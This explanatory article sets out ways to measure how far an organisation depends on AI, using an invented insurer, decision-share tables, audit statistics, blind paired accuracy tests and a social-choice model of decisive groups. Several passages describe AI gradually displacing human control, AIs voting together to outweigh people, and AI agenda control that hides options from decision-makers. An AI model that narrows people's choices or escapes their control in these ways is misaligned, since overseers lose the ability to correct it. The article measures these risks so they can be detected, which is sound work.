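# Measuring how far an organisation depends on AI

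## What dependence on AI means and why anyone measures it

An organisation depends on an AI system to the extent that it would do worse without it. Insurers, hospitals and software firms now use AI systems for much of their work, and their boards, customers and regulators want to know how hard it would be to stop using them. Proposed measures include the AI-free share, which is the share of decisions that people make without any AI input, and the accuracy ratio, which is the accuracy of people working alone divided by the accuracy of the AI on the same cases.

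The worked examples use an invented insurer that settles 10,000 claims a month with the help of an AI system. Someone on its staff has to report how far the company depends on that system. The first difficulty is that people use "dependence" to mean several different things.

### Use, reliance and dependence

AI use is how often an organisation's work passes through an AI system. An insurer, for example, can count this from its logs. Reliance is how far a person's decision follows the AI's answer. Dependence is how much worse the organisation would do without the AI, and for how long.

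An organisation can use AI heavily without depending on it much. For example, a housing office might draft every letter to tenants with AI. If its staff wrote the letters themselves until last year and still have the old templates, they would fall a day or two behind without the AI and then catch up. A freight company might use AI for only one consignment in fifty, to work out the customs codes for unusual goods. If the two people who knew the codes have retired, losing the AI would leave those consignments in port until the company had hired and trained somebody, which could take months. The freight company depends on AI more, even though a count of AI use would rank the housing office far higher.

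Reliance is harder to measure than use, because agreement with the AI is weak evidence of reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) includes formulas for an agreement fraction (decisions that match the AI's, divided by all decisions) and a switch fraction (decisions that a person changed to match the AI's, divided by those where the two first disagreed). Suppose a claims handler records an opinion on 100 claims before seeing the AI's answers. 80 of the opinions match the AI's, and the handler changes 10 of the other 20 to match. The agreement fraction is 90% and the switch fraction is 50%, but the handler had reached 80 of the 90 matching decisions without the AI. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) criticises much of the earlier research for not measuring human performance both before and after people see the AI's advice. Without both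 measurements, nobody can separate reliance from what would have happened anyway.

Even a perfect measure of reliance would not measure dependence. A claims handler who always switches to the AI's answer may still be able to settle claims competently alone. Another may overrule the AI every day but work in a department that could not find its case files without the AI that sorts the post.

The literature has no settled vocabulary, so a figure labelled "dependence" needs checking before anyone compares it with another. In *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026), a paper on software engineers, dependence means building a technology into routine practice because it seems useful, efficient or necessary, which is closer to AI use as defined here. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which deals with individual chatbot users, distinguishes use from dependence in a way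 closer to the one above. Its criteria do not count a working conversation of 100 messages as dependency on length alone, and they allow extensive use where the person still functions independently.

A third usage appears in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026), which proposes a "Dependency Ratio". It divides the AI's baseline quality by the quality that person and AI reach together, and values between 0.8 and 1.0 count as AI-dominated. The ratio leaves out how well the person does alone, which is needed to tell how much they depend on the AI. If the AI scores 0.80 and the pair scores 0.90, the ratio is about 0.89 whether the person alone would score 0.85 or 0.30. Losing the AI would lower the quality by 0.05 in the first case and by 0.60 in the second.

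### Dependence as a counterfactual

That missing quantity is what the organisation could do without the AI. Measuring dependence therefore means making a counterfactual comparison between the organisation as it is and the same organisation with the AI withdrawn, which may never have happened. The loss from withdrawal has three parts: volume, quality and time.

Volume is the easiest to write down. Let V(t) be the number of claims the insurer would settle in month t after losing its AI. The shortfall in that month is 10,000 − V(t), and the total is the sum of the shortfalls until the insurer is back to its usual rate:

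volume lost = Σ [10,000 − V(t)]

If claims keep arriving at the same rate as before, this total is also the backlog. However, it doesn't show how the loss was spread over time. A shortfall of 3,000 claims in one month and a shortfall of 500 claims a month for six months give the same total but need quite different remedies.

Volume alone is also an inadequate measure, because the insurer could keep settling 10,000 claims a month by paying every one unread. The second loss to measure is therefore quality, the fall in the share of claims that the insurer decides correctly. Measuring it requires a ground truth, the answer against which the insurer scores a decision as right or wrong. The third loss, time, covers both the extra days a customer waits and the months before normal service returns. There is no obvious way to weigh a late payment against a wrong one, so the three losses are best reported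 separately.

The definition is vague unless it specifies how the AI is withdrawn. Losing a system overnight is worse than losing it at the end of a contract, with a year's notice. The effect also depends on what replaces the system, whether a rival's model, an older model or people with paper files. The insurer's performance with the AI should be compared with what it could do now without it, which may be much less than it did in the year before it adopted the AI. Experienced handlers may have left, and the number of claims may have grown.

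In *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants*, the philosopher John Danaher relays a contrast that David Krakauer drew between the abacus and the digital calculator. Skilled abacus users can still calculate well without the abacus because they have built a mental model of it, whereas people who lose a calculator have no such model to fall back on. Measuring only hours of use would miss this difference.

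Organisation theorists reached a similar definition long before AI. Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik, whose 1978 book founded resource dependence theory, separated the magnitude of an exchange (its share of everything an organisation takes in or puts out) from its criticality (whether the organisation can keep functioning without the resource). *Resource Dependence Theory* (Nienhüser, 2008) explains that an input can make up a very small part of total costs and still be critical, as the freight company's customs codes are. It also quotes an earlier formula from Richard Emerson (1962), in which one party's dependence on another rises with its stake in what the other provides and falls as that becomes available elsewhere. By that formula, the insurer could become less dependent on its supplier by lining up a second one, but if its AI use didn't change, it would still depend just as much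 on having some AI.

### Three reasons to measure it

The most far-reaching reason for measuring dependence on AI is the fear that people will lose influence over the institutions they live under. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and states have served people tolerably well partly because they needed people's labour and judgement. As AI replaces these, they expect both deliberate control, such as voting or striking, and the unplanned influence of human needs to weaken. Competition drives the process, since firms that insist on close human oversight risk losing out to firms that do not. To detect this loss of influence, the paper suggests tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI, the scale of unsupervised AI spending, and AI's share of GDP.

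These proposals try to capture who makes the decisions, which is hard to count. Kulveit and colleagues offer the corporate fraction as a direction for research, but do not define a "major" decision or say when an AI has "primarily" made one. Both words matter a great deal at the insurer. If the AI settles all 10,000 claims under rules that the directors wrote, people have kept one large decision and given up many small ones. If the AI also drafts the rules and the directors approve them without scrutiny, the count of claims is unchanged, but people have lost their influence over how claims are settled. Kulveit and colleagues list as an open problem how to distinguish AI that extends human abilities from AI that displaces human influence.

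Human influence also includes the ability to take back what has been delegated to AI. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that an organisation may keep the legal authority and the physical means to switch a system off and still find it very difficult to do so, because it has no workable alternative. For them, the important question is whether delegation can be reversed in practice. The counterfactual loss is therefore relevant to human influence too, although it cannot replace a record of who decides today.

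A more everyday concern is continuity of service, or whether customers would still get what they pay for if the AI stopped. Operational resilience rules require financial firms to consider this for any system they need. It became a practical concern for AI on 12 June 2026. At 5:21 pm Eastern time, the AI company Anthropic received a US government directive that barred it from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company disabled both models for all users late that day. Access returned on 1 July, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026).

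During those nineteen days, more than a hundred cybersecurity and technology executives asked the government to lift the ban, in a letter covered in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). They complained that the ban had "taken the best models away from defenders". The letter is good evidence that they wanted the models back, but not that they depended on them in the sense used here. Mythos was in limited preview, and many of the companies with access were using it to look for vulnerabilities and test new defences, so for them the ban may have delayed new benefits more than it interrupted an existing service. Anthropic's less powerful models, including Claude Opus 4.8, also stayed available throughout. A customer who could switch to one of those lost only the difference in capability and the time and effort of switching.

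The remaining reason to measure dependence is to find out whether the people who supervise the AI, or who would have to replace it, can still do the work. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) describes how a firm might fail to notice that they cannot. Plausible AI output makes it look as if the firm has replaced a human capability. Managers then hire fewer people and train fewer beginners, and the loss of skill becomes visible only when something breaks. Rohde writes that such firms "may preserve throughput while losing recovery capacity". Rohde proposes this mechanism on the basis of other people's research and does not measure how common it is.

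Endoscopists who routinely used AI to spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous, got worse at finding them without it. Their detection rate in unaided examinations fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% to 22.4%, according to figures from 2025 in Communications of the ACM. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes over the same period, such as in the patients or the workload, may have contributed to the drop. But measuring AI use alone would not have revealed the drop.

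These purposes can lead to different judgements of the same organisation. Suppose the insurer's AI settles every claim alone and a rival supplier's system could take over within the hour. The service is safe, but there may be little human influence or staff skill left. Or suppose the handlers practise by hand every month and do it well, but there are far too few of them for 10,000 claims. Their skill is intact, but the service would still stall without the AI. Validity, the degree to which a number measures what it is said to measure, therefore has to be judged separately for each purpose. A test of how well handlers work unaided may be a valid measure of skill and a very poor one of continuity.

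### When dependence is reasonable

Dependence is not in itself a fault. Hardly any office can work without electricity, and nobody thinks the worse of a company for that. Most people would say the same of calculators. Danaher quotes the mathematician Alfred North Whitehead, who wrote in 1911 that civilisation advances by extending the number of operations "we can perform without thinking about them". The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, in an essay for The Atlantic excerpted in MindBlog's *The Age of De-Skilling* (2025), recalls the old observation that no one person knows how to make a pencil, because it takes foresters, miners, chemists and others, each depending on the rest. An insurer with a high dependence figure may have replaced its old way of settling claims with a better one, and keeping a full staff trained in the old way would cost its customers money.

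Danaher makes the most careful case for this view. Where a task matters only for its results, losing the ability to do it does harm only if the user is cut off from the tool or the tool breaks down. Whether to keep an independent ability then depends on how likely disconnection or breakdown is and how severe the effects would be, and Danaher judged total disconnection to be relatively rare. The argument seems right for personal assistants, which were its subject, but Danaher set commercial uses aside. At an insurer, much of the loss would fall on policyholders, who did not choose the AI. The June withdrawal also showed that a particular model can become unavailable in an evening for reasons unrelated to the customer.

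The comparison with calculators also has a weakness. Kulveit and colleagues note that calculators took over arithmetic but left people to understand when and how to apply it, whereas AI systems increasingly do both. This difference matters most when the concern is human influence. It is a much weaker argument against a company letting software read invoices, provided the company has another way to get them read.

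*The fundamental skills approach to deskilling* (2026), a conference abstract in philosophy, proposes judging dependence by the kind of skill at stake. It recommends avoiding deskilling in "fundamental skills" and worrying less about the rest. In its examples, relying on a pocket calculator seems fine, but there seems to be something wrong with relying on a language model to write one's first academic essay. For the insurer, the nearest equivalent of a fundamental skill might be whatever a handler has to know to tell that the AI has got a claim wrong.

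Some people would even read a high figure as good news. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026), a framework for rating companies' progress with AI, includes a question on automated decisions. A company scores 1 if people make all its recurring decisions, and 9 if it has fully automated more than 55% of them, with people reviewing only the exceptions. The same insurer could look advanced on that scale and worrying to Kulveit and colleagues. Either reading gives its managers a motive to game the figure, that is, to improve it without improving what it stands for. If they wanted a higher AI-free share, for example, they could log each manual decision as three.

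## Counting the decisions made without AI

A count has to start with a definition of a decision, because what one definition treats as a single manual decision, another may treat as three. To calculate its AI-free share, the insurer also has to list the levels of AI input, choose the denominator, collect records and audit a sample of them. Depending on these choices, its staff could defend an AI-free share of 4%, 10% or 30% for the same month.

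### Defining a decision

An insurer handling a claim for a burst pipe makes four decisions: whether the policy covers the damage, whether the claim looks fraudulent, whether to send an inspector and how much to pay. If it counted each one separately, 10,000 such claims would produce 40,000 decisions, and a claim that went through an AI fraud check before a person handled the rest would be three-quarters AI-free.

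*Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a briefing from MIT's Center for Information Systems Research based on interviews with 27 executives at nine companies, argues that a decision consists of framing, acting and learning rather than a single moment of choice. Framing means defining the problem, the constraints and what would count as success. Acting means gathering information, weighing options and authorising one of them. Learning means watching the results and changing the system in response. At One New Zealand, a telecommunications company, leaders decided that the company must never get a customer's price wrong, and that constraint helps determine which customer interactions it automates. A count of those interactions would include thousands of automated answers but omit the leaders' decision about pricing.

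To count decisions, the insurer needs a unit that occurs once per claim and leaves a record. The obvious choice is the settlement, when the company commits itself to paying a claim in full, paying part of it or refusing it. Framing decisions, such as the rules on which claims the AI may settle alone, are too few and too different from one another for a percentage to mean much. The insurer would do better to list them and note who drafted and who approved each rule. If the directors changed twelve rules last year and an AI system drafted nine of them, a reader should see that in words, because it would not be noticeable in a yearly total of 120,000 claims.

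### The levels of AI input

Next, the insurer sorts the month's claims by the highest level of AI involvement each one reached. A claim with both an AI summary and an AI recommendation goes under the recommendation.

| What the AI did | Claims | Share of all claims |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 400 | 4% |
| Sorted or summarised the file | 600 | 6% |
| Recommended an outcome to an adjuster | 2,000 | 20% |
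| Decided alone | 7,000 | 70% |

If any involvement of AI counts as input, only the 400 untouched claims are AI-free, a share of 4%. If sorting and summarising don't count, the share rises to 10%. If recommendations don't count either, because an adjuster still made the decision, it rises to 30%.

The lowest figure is the share of claims that people settle with no AI involved. The middle one is the share in which a person formed a view without first seeing the AI's opinion, and the highest is the share in which a person had the final say. Each figure is useful, but few people who read that an insurer's decisions are "30% AI-free" would guess that an AI had recommended the outcome in two-thirds of them. The insurer should therefore publish the whole table, or at least print the definition next to the number.

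The levels rank how much of the deciding the AI does, which doesn't always match how much it affects the result. Suppose an AI system summarises an 80-page file and leaves out the letter in which the customer reported the leak on time. The adjuster reads the summary and refuses the claim for late reporting. Under the 10% definition, that refusal counts as AI-free, even though the AI's omission caused it. An AI recommendation that the adjuster ignored would have affected the result less.

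Whether the 400 untouched claims count as AI-free also depends on how they reached a person. If a fixed rule sent them, such as one directing every claim above a certain amount to a senior adjuster, they are untouched in the ordinary sense. If the AI examined all 10,000 claims and passed on the 400 it could not handle, it has sorted every claim, and the strictest AI-free share is zero.

### Choosing the denominator

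Dividing by the number of claims gives a cracked windscreen the same weight as a burnt-out warehouse. The insurer can divide by their value instead. If the 400 untouched claims carry a quarter of the month's total value, the strictest AI-free share is 25% by value and 4% by number, and the average untouched claim is worth eight times as much as the average of the rest. Both shares are correct, and the gap between them shows that the insurer has kept people on its largest claims.

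Measuring by value has its own drawbacks. One very large claim can move the figure by several points in a month. The insurer also has to use the amount claimed rather than the amount paid, or the calculation would leave out every refused claim, and refusals are the decisions customers most want a person to look at.

A share can also fall without people doing any less. Suppose the insurer settled 5,000 claims a month two years ago, 400 of them without AI, which is an AI-free share of 8%. If it then used AI to take on twice as many claims, the share would fall to 4% even though staff still settled 400 by hand. That fall matters if the concern is that people are losing influence, but the unchanged 400 is more relevant to whether staff still get any practice, so the count should be reported alongside the percentage.

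Some decisions are missing from the denominator. Suppose a chatbot on the insurer's website tells 500 customers a month that their policies don't cover their losses, so they never file a claim. The chatbot has in effect refused 500 claims, but the claims department has no record of them. Including them would lower the strictest share only slightly, from 4% to 3.8%, but would greatly increase the number of refusals that no person had seen.

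A single share for the whole company can also hide where people still decide. MIT CISR sorts decisions by ambiguity (how unclear the answer is from the data) and risk (how bad a mistake would be) into four kinds, which are routine, consequential, exploratory and strategic. The insurer could adapt this by calculating a separate AI-free share for simple small claims, simple large ones, disputed small ones and disputed large ones. If the overall share is 4%, people might be deciding almost none of the simple small claims without AI but a third of the disputed large ones. That would worry most people less than a share of 4% in every group.

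### Collecting records and auditing them

To classify a claim, the insurer needs to know which AI systems processed the file before the settlement, what each produced, whether the adjuster opened that output, and who or what made the final commitment. Much of this should be in the claims software's logs. The insurer also needs to know the order of events, because an adjuster who wrote down a decision at 10:05 and opened the AI's recommendation at 10:20 decided without it.

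Some claims will have incomplete records, and the insurer should not assume that these are AI-free. If 100 of the 400 apparently untouched claims had no usable log, the insurer should report an AI-free share of between 3% and 4% and list the 100 claims as unknown.

Auditors then check the classification by drawing claims at random and reconstructing what happened to each, from the file, the logs and a conversation with the adjuster. Suppose they examine 400 of the 10,000 claims and find that 16 were AI-free. The estimate is 4%, but another random 400 would probably have given a slightly different number. The Wilson formula, a standard method for proportions close to zero, gives the range:

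[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share in the sample (0.04), n is the sample size (400), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is about 2.5% to 6.4%, or between 250 and 640 claims a month. If two such audits showed the share falling from 5% to 4%, the difference might be due to chance. Auditing 1,600 claims would narrow the range to roughly 3.1% to 5.1%, but would cost four times as much.

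Auditors can check fewer claims if the logs are reliable whenever they record AI use. Any mistakes are then likely to be among the 400 claims logged as untouched by AI, so the auditors can concentrate on those. If they checked 200 of them and found AI input in 30, the estimate of claims decided without AI would fall by 15%, from 400 to 340, or from 4% to 3.4% of all claims. A small sample of the other 9,600 would show whether the logs also record AI use where there was none.

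The interval accounts only for sampling error, not for disagreement between auditors over how to classify a file or for AI use that left no trace. When auditors find no evidence of AI use, they can hardly prove that the adjuster worked without it, so an audited AI-free share is more likely to be too high than too low.

### Input that the records miss

Some AI input comes through ordinary software. The search box in a claims system may use AI to rank documents, an email program may summarise a customer's messages, and a garage may send in a repair estimate that its own AI produced from photographs. A supplier can add such a feature in a routine update, so claims that would have involved no AI last month may be summarised by AI this month without anyone at the insurer deciding to use it. The insurer needs an inventory of its software, with the date on which each AI feature went live.

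The count also needs a cut-off for what qualifies as AI input. If a spelling checker qualified, the AI-free share would be close to zero everywhere and couldn't be used to compare organisations. One workable rule is to count software as input if it responds to the content of the claim and its output could change the settlement. Software that ranks evidence meets that test, but a spelling checker normally does not.

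Employees' own use of AI is harder to find, because many hide it. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a 2025 global survey of 48,000 people in which 58% of employees regularly used AI tools for work. Free public tools were more common among them than tools from the employer, 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their organisation's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing when they used it. The paper also cites an earlier survey by Microsoft and LinkedIn, in which 52% of people who used AI at work were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks. If the insurer's adjusters behave like these employees, they will answer "no" too often to the question "Did you use AI?" on a claim form, perhaps especially for large and difficult claims.

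These surveys covered many kinds of work, so the insurer cannot directly apply their percentages to its 400 claims. Much of the hidden use may have nothing to do with decisions. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), which deals with critical infrastructure, lists drafting, summarising, coding and data analysis among the reported uses, but also operational decision support. An adjuster who pastes a medical report into a public chatbot for a summary moves the claim from the first row of the table to the second, and asking the chatbot whether the injury is consistent with the accident moves it to the third.

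Network logs record some of this, but not what people do on their own phones. Survey researchers have an old method for questions that people don't like to answer honestly. Each adjuster secretly tosses a coin, answers "yes" on heads whatever the truth, and answers truthfully on tails. Nobody can tell from a "yes" whether that adjuster used AI. But about half of the adjusters will say yes because of the coin. If 60% say yes, the other 10% come from the half who answered truthfully, so roughly 20% of all adjusters used AI. This is better than a form that invites a false answer, though with a few dozen adjusters the estimate would be very rough, and it counts people who used AI, not claims on which they used it.

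AI input can also go unnoticed when a person chooses from options that an AI system has arranged. In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), the technology executive Tony Bader describes a recruiter with an AI-generated shortlist, a credit officer with a risk score and a procurement director with a ranked list of suppliers. All three approve the final decision, but the AI has already determined what they look at first and what they never see. Bader recommends that companies record what a system ranked, filtered, summarised or set as the default, as well as who approved the outcome. The article is an opinion piece and has no data on how often the arrangement changes the choice. Its advice is still easy to follow, since software that produces a ranking can usually store it.

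### When a recommendation amounts to a decision

The 2,000 claims with a recommendation are the row in the table most open to dispute. An adjuster signed each one, but an adjuster who signs whatever the AI recommends adds little to the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a similar arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case.

SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. It told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret and pointed out that its clients made the lending decisions. EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject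 to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The court therefore had to determine whether the score was itself a decision or only preparation for the lender's decision.

The CJEU held that the score was a decision where it played a "determining role" in the granting of credit. It relied on the referring German court's finding that banks refused consumers with an insufficient score in almost all cases. The judges were also concerned that if only the bank's final act counted as a decision, the score would escape the rules on automated decisions. The customer would then be unable to get an explanation, because SCHUFA would not owe one and the bank generally would not have the information.

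The ruling is conditional. According to the court's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), scoring counts as an automated decision "in so far as" clients give it that determining role. The court set no percentage for "almost all". It was also interpreting a legal right in a case with three parties, whereas the insurer's adjusters work for the company that runs the AI. The insurer is not obliged to use the same test when it measures its dependence on AI.

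The test is still useful because it looks at what happens in practice, not at whose name is on the form. Suppose the AI recommended refusing 300 of the 2,000 claims and the adjusters refused 294 of them. That would closely resemble the pattern in the SCHUFA case, but agreement alone doesn't prove reliance. The insurer could check by having some adjusters judge a sample of claims without seeing the recommendations. If their refusals were quite different, there would be a strong case for treating the recommendation as the decision. Moving all 2,000 claims into the bottom row would raise the number the AI decides alone from 7,000 to 9,000 and reduce the most generous AI-free share from 30% to 10%.

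### The autonomous share

The autonomous share is the number of decisions that the AI makes alone, divided by all decisions. For the insurer it is 0.70. Subtracting it from 1 gives 0.30, which matches the AI-free share only under the most generous definition. Otherwise, neither measure counts some of the decisions to which people and AI both contribute, which at the insurer amount to 2,600 claims.

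Mairittha, Phorncharoenmusikul and Worapradidth (2025), in *AI Autonomy Coefficient (α)*, propose the autonomous share as a test of whether an AI product is what its seller claims. They are concerned about companies that advertise automation while hidden workers do most of the job. They treat a high share as good. A healthy system should score between 0.8 and 1.0, and they consider a product marketed as AI that scores below 0.5 to be a human service. The insurer's 0.70 is above the lower threshold but short of the target, so its engineers would have to automate more. For somebody worried about dependence, that change would make the problem worse.

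Under their definition, a decision still counts as the AI's own if a person checks it only later or from time to time. That seems right for the insurer's claims. A supervisor who reviews a sample of payments the following month may improve the system but has not taken part in those decisions.

The evidence for the coefficient comes from one case study, in which Mairittha and colleagues report a score of 0.38 for an existing system and 0.85 for its successor after three rounds of re-engineering. The two scores measure different things, so the case study doesn't show that autonomy in use rose from 0.38 to 0.85. The 0.38 is the share of decisions that the old system made alone in operation. The 0.85 is the share of tasks on which the new system and people agreed in a trial, where the people judged the same tasks without seeing the AI's answers. If a company had a person approve every decision,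 a system with 85% agreement would still have an autonomous share of zero in operation. Agreement also doesn't show who was right when the two differed, or whether both were wrong when they agreed. Mairittha and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs testing on many more systems and that the 0.5 limit may not suit fields such as medicine.

*The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* also rewards automation, and its question about decisions shows what happens when one scale mixes different levels of input. Between the lowest answer (no automation) and the highest (more than 55% of decisions fully automated), the question offers three others:

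- AI assists with fewer than 10%;
- AI recommends the outcome of 10–30%, with human approval;
- 30–55% are automated, and people can override them.

The percentages rise steadily, but what they measure changes from assistance to recommendation to automation. If AI recommends the outcome of 80% of a company's decisions and people approve every one, the company fits none of the categories. The insurer easily fits the top category. That category also begins at 55% in the questionnaire but at 60% in the scoring guide, so a company at 57% could get different scores depending on which document the assessor used.

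The index sensibly requires a company that picks either of the two highest answers to attach proof, such as a contract or an internal dashboard. Without it, the assessor lowers the company's score to the middle of the scale. This matters because companies seldom disclose how many of their decisions they have fully automated, and the paper estimates that public sources settle only 40–55% of the scoring range for this part of the index. Someone checking an AI-free share should reverse the rule and demand proof that AI was absent.

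### Counting who could settle a decision

All of these shares depend on assigning each decision to a level. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), of the American policy research organisation RAND, take a different approach in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups decide. A group is decisive if its members can settle a matter by acting together, and a decisive group is minimal if losing any one member would stop it being decisive. They propose tracking the distribution of decisive groups, the size of the minimal ones, and how many people and AIs those contain.

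In one example committee, three people and two AIs vote on a claim, and three votes decide the outcome. Any three of the five members form a minimal decisive group, so there are ten such groups. Only one consists entirely of people. Six contain two people and one AI, and three contain one person and both AIs. The table compares this committee with some alternatives, all under majority rule.

| Members | Votes needed | Minimal groups | All human | Mixed | All AI |
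|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 people | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 people, 2 AIs | 3 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 people, 2 AIs | 3 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 people, 3 AIs | 3 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

Adding two AIs to the original committee is an example of what Moon and Boudreaux call AI enfranchisement, in which AIs gain decision-making power of their own. The people can still prevail, but only if they are unanimous, whereas before any two of them were enough. If one person then leaves, the people can no longer settle anything without an AI. Moon and Boudreaux call this second pathway human disenfranchisement, meaning that fewer people hold decision-making roles. If a third AI replaces that person, the AIs can decide without any people.

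The raw count can mislead, however. Only one group in ten is all-human, but people have not lost nine-tenths of their power, because the AIs in that committee cannot win a vote without at least one person. The count also treats every group as equally likely to form. If the two AIs are copies of the same model, they will probably vote the same way, and then any one person who sides with them defeats the other two people. In practice, the AIs' tendency to vote together may matter more than the number of groups.

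Most of the insurer's claims never go to a committee, but the method can still detect changes that don't affect the AI-free share. The AI is a decisive group by itself for the 7,000 automated claims, as is the adjuster for the 2,000 claims with a recommendation. If the insurer starts requiring adjusters to get a supervisor's consent to depart from the recommendation, an adjuster can settle one of those claims only together with either the AI or the supervisor. Adjusters lose the power to overrule the AI on their own, but every version of the AI-free share stays the same.

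Moon and Boudreaux describe an end state in which a single minimal group is decisive for every choice. They want organisations to monitor how close they are to that state, and they propose minimum levels of human participation for high-stakes fields. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux stresses the trend over any single reading, because thousands of reasonable decisions to delegate can leave an organisation in which no person is really deciding anything. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override the AI, how much time they have to decide and how wide the AI's authority has become. The insurer could take the first two from its logs. The researchers are still developing the "agency audits" that would turn the model into a routine assessment.

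The third pathway, agenda control, is the hardest to count. The AI has no vote, but it determines which options people see. Three adjusters might choose unanimously between two settlement offers that an AI had picked out of ten. All the minimal groups on that committee are human, and people make the final decision, but no group of adjusters can choose an offer they don't know exists. As Boudreaux explains, people would not notice that anything was missing.

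The insurer could test for agenda control on a sample of claims. An experienced adjuster would list the options from the original file without seeing the AI's list. A second adjuster would then choose from the two lists combined, without knowing the source of each option. Suppose that in 6 of 50 claims, the second adjuster picked an option the AI had left out. In those six, the adjuster who originally handled the claim was never offered that option, even though the log would have recorded the decision as a human one.

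## Comparing human and AI accuracy on the same cases

The accuracy ratio is unaided human accuracy divided by AI accuracy. It is meant to show how well people would do if they had to make every decision, which a count of who makes each decision doesn't show. The insurer can get both accuracy figures from a blind paired test, in which adjusters and the AI judge the same claims without seeing each other's answers.

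### Running the test

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes such a test for hospitals considering adopting a language model. Clinicians record a diagnosis and a plan before seeing any of the model's output. Evaluators then run a fixed version of the model on the same information and score both sets of answers against a reference standard they chose in advance. The insurer can follow the same steps.

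The company picks 500 claims at random from everything it closed last year, including claims that the AI settled alone. If it sampled only claims that adjusters had handled, the cases would probably be harder than its full workload. Staff then remove the AI's summary, the AI's recommendation and the final settlement from each file. One adjuster who has never worked on the claim then judges it, since one adjuster per claim is the normal practice. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) instead uses the most common answer of three raters as the human result, which would probably overstate human accuracy at a company that can afford only one adjuster per claim.

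*Man and machine* (2026) reports that people were considerably less accurate at predicting reoffending in studies that didn't tell them straight away whether each prediction was right. Adjusters seldom get such feedback at work, so they shouldn't get it in the test. But they can usually phone a customer or ask for another photograph, so a test that confines them to the file may understate their accuracy at work.

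The insurer fixes the AI's version and runs it several times to see how much its answers vary. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) treats this randomness as a source of error in tests that let candidates use AI. It also recommends measuring the AI's score again whenever the model changes. An accuracy ratio therefore needs a date and a model version next to it.

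Finally, a panel of senior adjusters works out the correct settlement of each claim from the original documents, without seeing either set of answers. Before scoring, the insurer also decides what counts as a correct answer. It might require the same outcome as the panel's (pay in full, pay in part or refuse) and an amount within 5% of the panel's.

Suppose the adjusters are right on 440 of the 500 claims (88%) and the AI on 470 (94%). The accuracy ratio is 0.88 ÷ 0.94, or about 0.94.

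### What the ratio hides

When both accuracies are high, dividing one by the other makes a large difference in errors look small. The adjusters made 60 errors and the AI made 30, yet the ratio is 0.94. If people scored 98% and the AI scored 99%, the ratio would be 0.99, but people would still be making twice as many errors. Careless work can also produce a high ratio. If 85% of claims deserve payment in full, an adjuster who approved every claim without reading it would score 85%, for a ratio of 0.90.

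The ratio is also hard to interpret over time, because it has two moving parts.

| | People | AI | Ratio | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 88% | 94% | 0.94 | 6 |
| A better model arrives | 88% | 97% | 0.91 | 9 |
| People and AI both get worse | 85% | 90.8% | 0.94 | 5.8 |

In the second row, the ratio falls although nobody has lost any skill. Withdrawing the better model would now lower the insurer's accuracy by nine points instead of six, so the fall matters, but a manager who mistook it for deskilling might order unnecessary training. In the third row, the adjusters' accuracy has fallen by three points and the AI's has also slipped, perhaps because the claims have changed, but neither decline is visible in the ratio. The insurer should therefore report both accuracies and both error counts every time. The ratio is optional.

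### Errors that people and the AI share

Each claim in the test has one of four results: both right, only the AI right, only the adjuster right, or both wrong. Two teams of adjusters with the same ratio can have very different mixes of these results.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 416 | 437 |
| Only the AI right | 54 | 33 |
| Only the adjuster right | 24 | 3 |
| Both wrong | 6 | 27 |

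Each team is right on 440 claims and the AI on 470, but Team A is right on 24 of the 30 claims the AI gets wrong, and Team B on only 3. If the insurer wants people to catch the AI's errors, Team A is far more useful. It may catch fewer than 24 in practice, because adjusters who see the AI's answer may follow it.

If the insurer loses the AI altogether, the overlap makes no difference, and the relevant figure is the accuracy of people working alone. Either team would get 12% of claims wrong instead of the AI's 6%. In a month of 10,000 claims, that is 600 extra wrong decisions, assuming the team could get through them all.

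Amoei and colleagues recommend comparing the number of shared errors with the number expected by chance. If the errors were independent, adjusters and the AI would both be wrong on 0.12 × 0.06 × 500 = 3.6 claims. Team A's 6 shared errors are 1.7 times that number and Team B's 27 are 7.5 times. Some excess is normal, because certain claims are hard for everyone.

Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital might reject a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the chance level. Their own calculation shows that such a fine threshold needs many cases. At the error rates in their example, a clinician and a model with independent errors would pass in only 3% of audits of 1,000 cases, and in 60% of audits of 20,000. The insurer's 500 claims are enough to distinguish Team A from Team B, but not for much more. By the Wilson formula, Team A's 24 out of 30 has a 95% interval of about 63% to 90%.

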